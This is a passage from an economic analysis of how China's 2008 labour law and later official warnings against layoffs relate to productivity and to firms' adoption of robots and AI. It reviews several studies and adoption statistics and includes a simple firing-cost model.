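*Strengthening worker benefits or destroying jobs* takes this approach. Surviving firms kept adding workers after 2008 because the economy was growing so fast, but employment and wages at the more exposed firms fell relative to those at other firms. The lower relative wages may have helped the more exposed firms pay for social insurance.

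This fits the critics' view of hiring, but it doesn't show what happened to productivity. Average output per worker can rise even if no firm gets better at what it does, either because firms that hire fewer people may choose them more carefully or because the weakest firms close.

Investors may have expected a real improvement. Ji and Wei (2013), in *Learning from a Puzzle*, found that the law appears to have raised the share prices of labour-intensive firms relative to others, although it should have cost those firms most. One of the four explanations they consider is that stricter enforcement makes firms' promises believable. A firm may want to promise its workers fair treatment in return for effort, but workers will not believe the promise if the firm can break it cheaply. However, share prices reflect only what investors expected, and the Chinese stock market went through a huge boom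 and crash in 2007 and 2008.

The law also appears to have made firms more cautious. According to VoxChina's *Employment Protection and Corporate Cash Holdings*, labour-intensive firms held significantly more cash after the law was enacted. A firm that can't cut its wage bill quickly in a bad year needs larger reserves, and it can't spend those reserves on new equipment or software. This is indirect evidence on investment, since a firm can also build up cash by borrowing or paying smaller dividends.

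Chen and Li (2025), in *灵活用工与企业全要素生产率*, give the critics more direct support. They studied companies listed in mainland China from 2010 to 2021, before and after the government tightened labour-dispatch rules in 2013 and 2014, and found that flexible staffing raised total factor productivity. They attribute the gain to lower labour costs, more innovation and better investment decisions. The effect was stronger in technologically advanced industries, the reported target of the ministry's warning. However, the new rules restricted one kind of flexible staffing and pushed some employers towards another, so it is hard to say whether the companies gained from flexibility or from changes the rules forced on them.

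*劳动法对生产率、就业和失业及劳动收入份额的影响* (Deakin and Pourkermani, 2024) looks at the whole country over a longer period. It uses an index of the strictness of labour law from 1970 to 2022 to estimate how the Chinese and British economies moved in the years after the index changed. Stricter law was associated with higher productivity in China, higher employment in Britain, and a larger share of national income for workers in both countries. This is weak evidence about cause, because China tightened its labour law during decades of extraordinary growth and we can't observe how its economy would have developed otherwise.

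The Chinese studies give no sign that the 2008 law badly damaged productivity, but they don't show that it made firms more efficient either.

### Why a firing cost can speed up automation

A firing cost has opposite effects on a job that somebody already holds and a job the firm has yet to fill. Let *w* be a worker's annual pay, *m* the annual cost of a machine that does the same work, *F* the firing cost, and *p* the chance that the firm will later have to cut the job anyway. For a new job, the firm chooses the machine if:

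*m* < *w* + *pF*

To replace someone it already employs, the firm must pay *F* now, so it does so only if:

*m* < *w* − (1 − *p*)*F*

Suppose a worker's pay is 100, the firing cost is 40 and the chance of later having to dismiss the worker is 50%. The firm then automates a new job if a machine costs less than 120, but replaces an existing worker only if the machine costs less than 80. Without a firing cost, both limits would be 100. Dismissal rules therefore slow automation in a firm that is restructuring its existing workforce and speed it up in a firm that is expanding.

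Jiang, Zhao and Ji (2025), in *劳动力市场灵活性、生产率波动与工业自动化发展*, tested whether strict dismissal rules lead firms to buy more robots. In their model, some workers become less productive after being hired, and a firm that expects this but cannot dismiss them buys more robots at the start. They assume that a robot's productivity stays constant, which is more realistic for a welding robot than for a language model.

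The paper's data cover 50 countries and 13 manufacturing industries from 1993 to 2019. Stricter dismissal law went with more robots in industries where productivity fluctuates most and in those that use the most labour. The gap in robot use between the most and least labour-intensive industries was larger in the country with the strictest law in 2019 than in the most flexible one, by about one robot for every $10 million of capital. The paper reports this difference as 10.47%, but its unit is robots per million dollars of capital, so the figure means about 0.1 robots per million dollars. For industries with the most and least fluctuating productivity, the equivalent difference was about one robot for every $26 million.

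Jiang and colleagues also examined the 2008 law, using more than 2.5 million yearly observations of Chinese firms. After 2008, robot imports rose more in labour-intensive industries than in others. The estimated coefficient was 0.023 for the logarithm of the number of robots and 0.138 for the logarithm of their value. Since most firms presumably imported no robots, these estimates are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

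The result is plausible, partly because other rises in labour costs had a similar effect. Fan, Hu and Tang's *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China* compared neighbouring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders, where minimum wages differed. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10% higher minimum wage raised the chance that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points, or 11 more firms in every 10,000. Between 2004 and 2007 the effect was negligible. It may have grown because robots became cheaper or more capable, or because the new labour law made it harder for firms to avoid higher labour costs in other ways.

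Jiang and colleagues conclude that badly designed protection causes too much automation and harms employment, but they measured robots rather than jobs. Freeman, Liu and colleagues found in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China* that firms adopting robots between 2001 and 2012 later employed more people and had higher productivity and average wages. Some of the added jobs may have come from competitors, as with Peng's study of AI.

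Research on Western countries has found fewer robots where dismissal law is stricter, possibly because firms that cannot easily shrink are wary of any large investment. Fast growth may explain why research on China found the opposite, since Chinese factories were creating many new jobs that robots could fill. Today's technology companies are mostly trying to reduce or hold down their headcount, so firing costs are more likely to slow their adoption of AI.

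Ordinary firing costs matter less, in either direction, when AI is cheap. If the software costs 10 a year instead of 90, the firm in the example replaces its existing worker unless the firing cost exceeds 180, nearly two years' pay. Severance for a young Chinese employee is far less than that. An instruction to keep everyone could be a much larger obstacle than severance.

### How fast Chinese firms are adopting AI

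The adoption figures show no obvious sign that concern about jobs is slowing AI adoption in China. According to IDC, the share of industrial enterprises using large models and AI agents rose from under 10% to nearly half in 2025. The share using them in several areas of the business grew even faster, from 1.7% to 35%, according to China Daily's *AI powering China's industrial evolution*. If both sets of figures refer to all industrial enterprises, the proportion of adopters using AI in several areas rose from less than a fifth in 2024 to almost three quarters a year later.

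Xinhua gives a lower official figure, over 30%, for manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan. This is surprising because the official definition seems to include any AI technology, such as cameras that spot defects, while IDC counts only large models and agents.

The two figures most likely differ because they cover different firms. The official figure covers manufacturers above a low revenue threshold, many of them small. IDC counts industrial enterprises, which can include mines and power companies, and its sample may have had larger or more technically advanced firms. IDC may also count a trial in one department, which an official survey might leave out. A rise of 38 percentage points in a year would be extremely fast for any business technology, so some of it may come from a change in which firms answered or in what they called an agent. It is safer to use the official figure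 to judge how common AI is among manufacturers and IDC's to judge the direction of change.

The consultancy Sinolytics cites a lower figure from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. It says the "share of AI in manufacturing" rose from 19.9% in 2024 to 25.9% in 2025, "still behind R&D/marketing". That comparison suggests the figure is the share of AI uses that are in manufacturing, not the share of firms that use AI. Sinolytics adds that the benefits so far are mostly efficiency gains and seldom changes in how companies are organised. It blames poor data and difficulty putting projects into practice, not labour policy.

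Forecast spending also suggests that much of the adoption is shallow. IDC expects Chinese industry to spend 90 billion yuan a year on AI by 2028. China has roughly half a million industrial firms with annual revenue above 20 million yuan, so this averages about 180,000 yuan per firm, less than two average salaries. The biggest firms will spend far more, and many small ones almost nothing.

There are forecasts for 2026 but apparently no new adoption rate on either definition. Dou's *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports* covers IDC's March prediction that the number of active agents in Chinese companies would grow by more than 135% a year and pass 350 million by 2031. That implies around 5 million agents in 2026. IDC expects faster growth in China than in other major markets, but growth can be faster simply because it starts from a smaller base.

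No American figure seems to use either Chinese definition. The US Census Bureau's regular survey covers businesses of all sizes in almost every industry, and most of them are very small. Comparing its results with the share for larger Chinese manufacturers could exaggerate how far ahead China is.

These figures count against a strong version of Scanlon's prediction, in which worries about employment keep AI out of most Chinese companies. They provide little evidence about the warning's effect, because the increase IDC reported came largely before late 2025, and both main figures cover industry, whereas the ministry reportedly spoke mainly to technology companies. They also don't test Chan's argument, since a company that pays for AI and keeps all its staff counts as an adopter even if it gains nothing.

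### From a published law to an unwritten warning

The 2008 law was public, permanent and enforceable in court, so firms could expect it to last for a robot's working life. A company that gets a phone call from an official may expect the pressure to ease within a year, which gives it a reason to postpone layoffs but much less reason to redesign its operations. In the cross-country data of Jiang and colleagues, the effect of a major reform on robot use was largest after one year and then faded. If the warnings had a similar effect, firms would be using different AI models at different prices by the time it appeared in annual statistics.

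AI software is also easier to abandon than a robot. A firm can subscribe for a month, use it for some of an employee's tasks and cancel if the results are poor. This makes it easier to adopt AI without deciding whom to dismiss, so the warning probably slows adoption less than it slows the job cuts that might follow. This is a guess, because the older studies cover factories much better than software companies.

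The most useful new evidence would compare output per worker at similar firms under different levels of official pressure. Gallagher and colleagues found that enforcement of the 2008 law varied substantially between cities, and informal pressure probably does too. Researchers could compare offices of the same company that do similar work with the same AI tools but fall under different city labour bureaus. They would need quarterly figures from before and after late 2025, and an independent measure of how hard each bureau pressed employers.

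They would also have to count contractors' hours. Otherwise, an office that replaced employees with agency staff would appear more productive. They would have to include spending on AI too, because output per worker can rise even when the software costs more than it saves.

If offices under more pressure used less AI, that would support Scanlon's prediction. If they used as much AI as other offices but produced less per worker, Chan would be right about the cost to firms. If they used more AI in new work and hired fewer people, the pressure would be having the same effect Jiang and colleagues found with robots.
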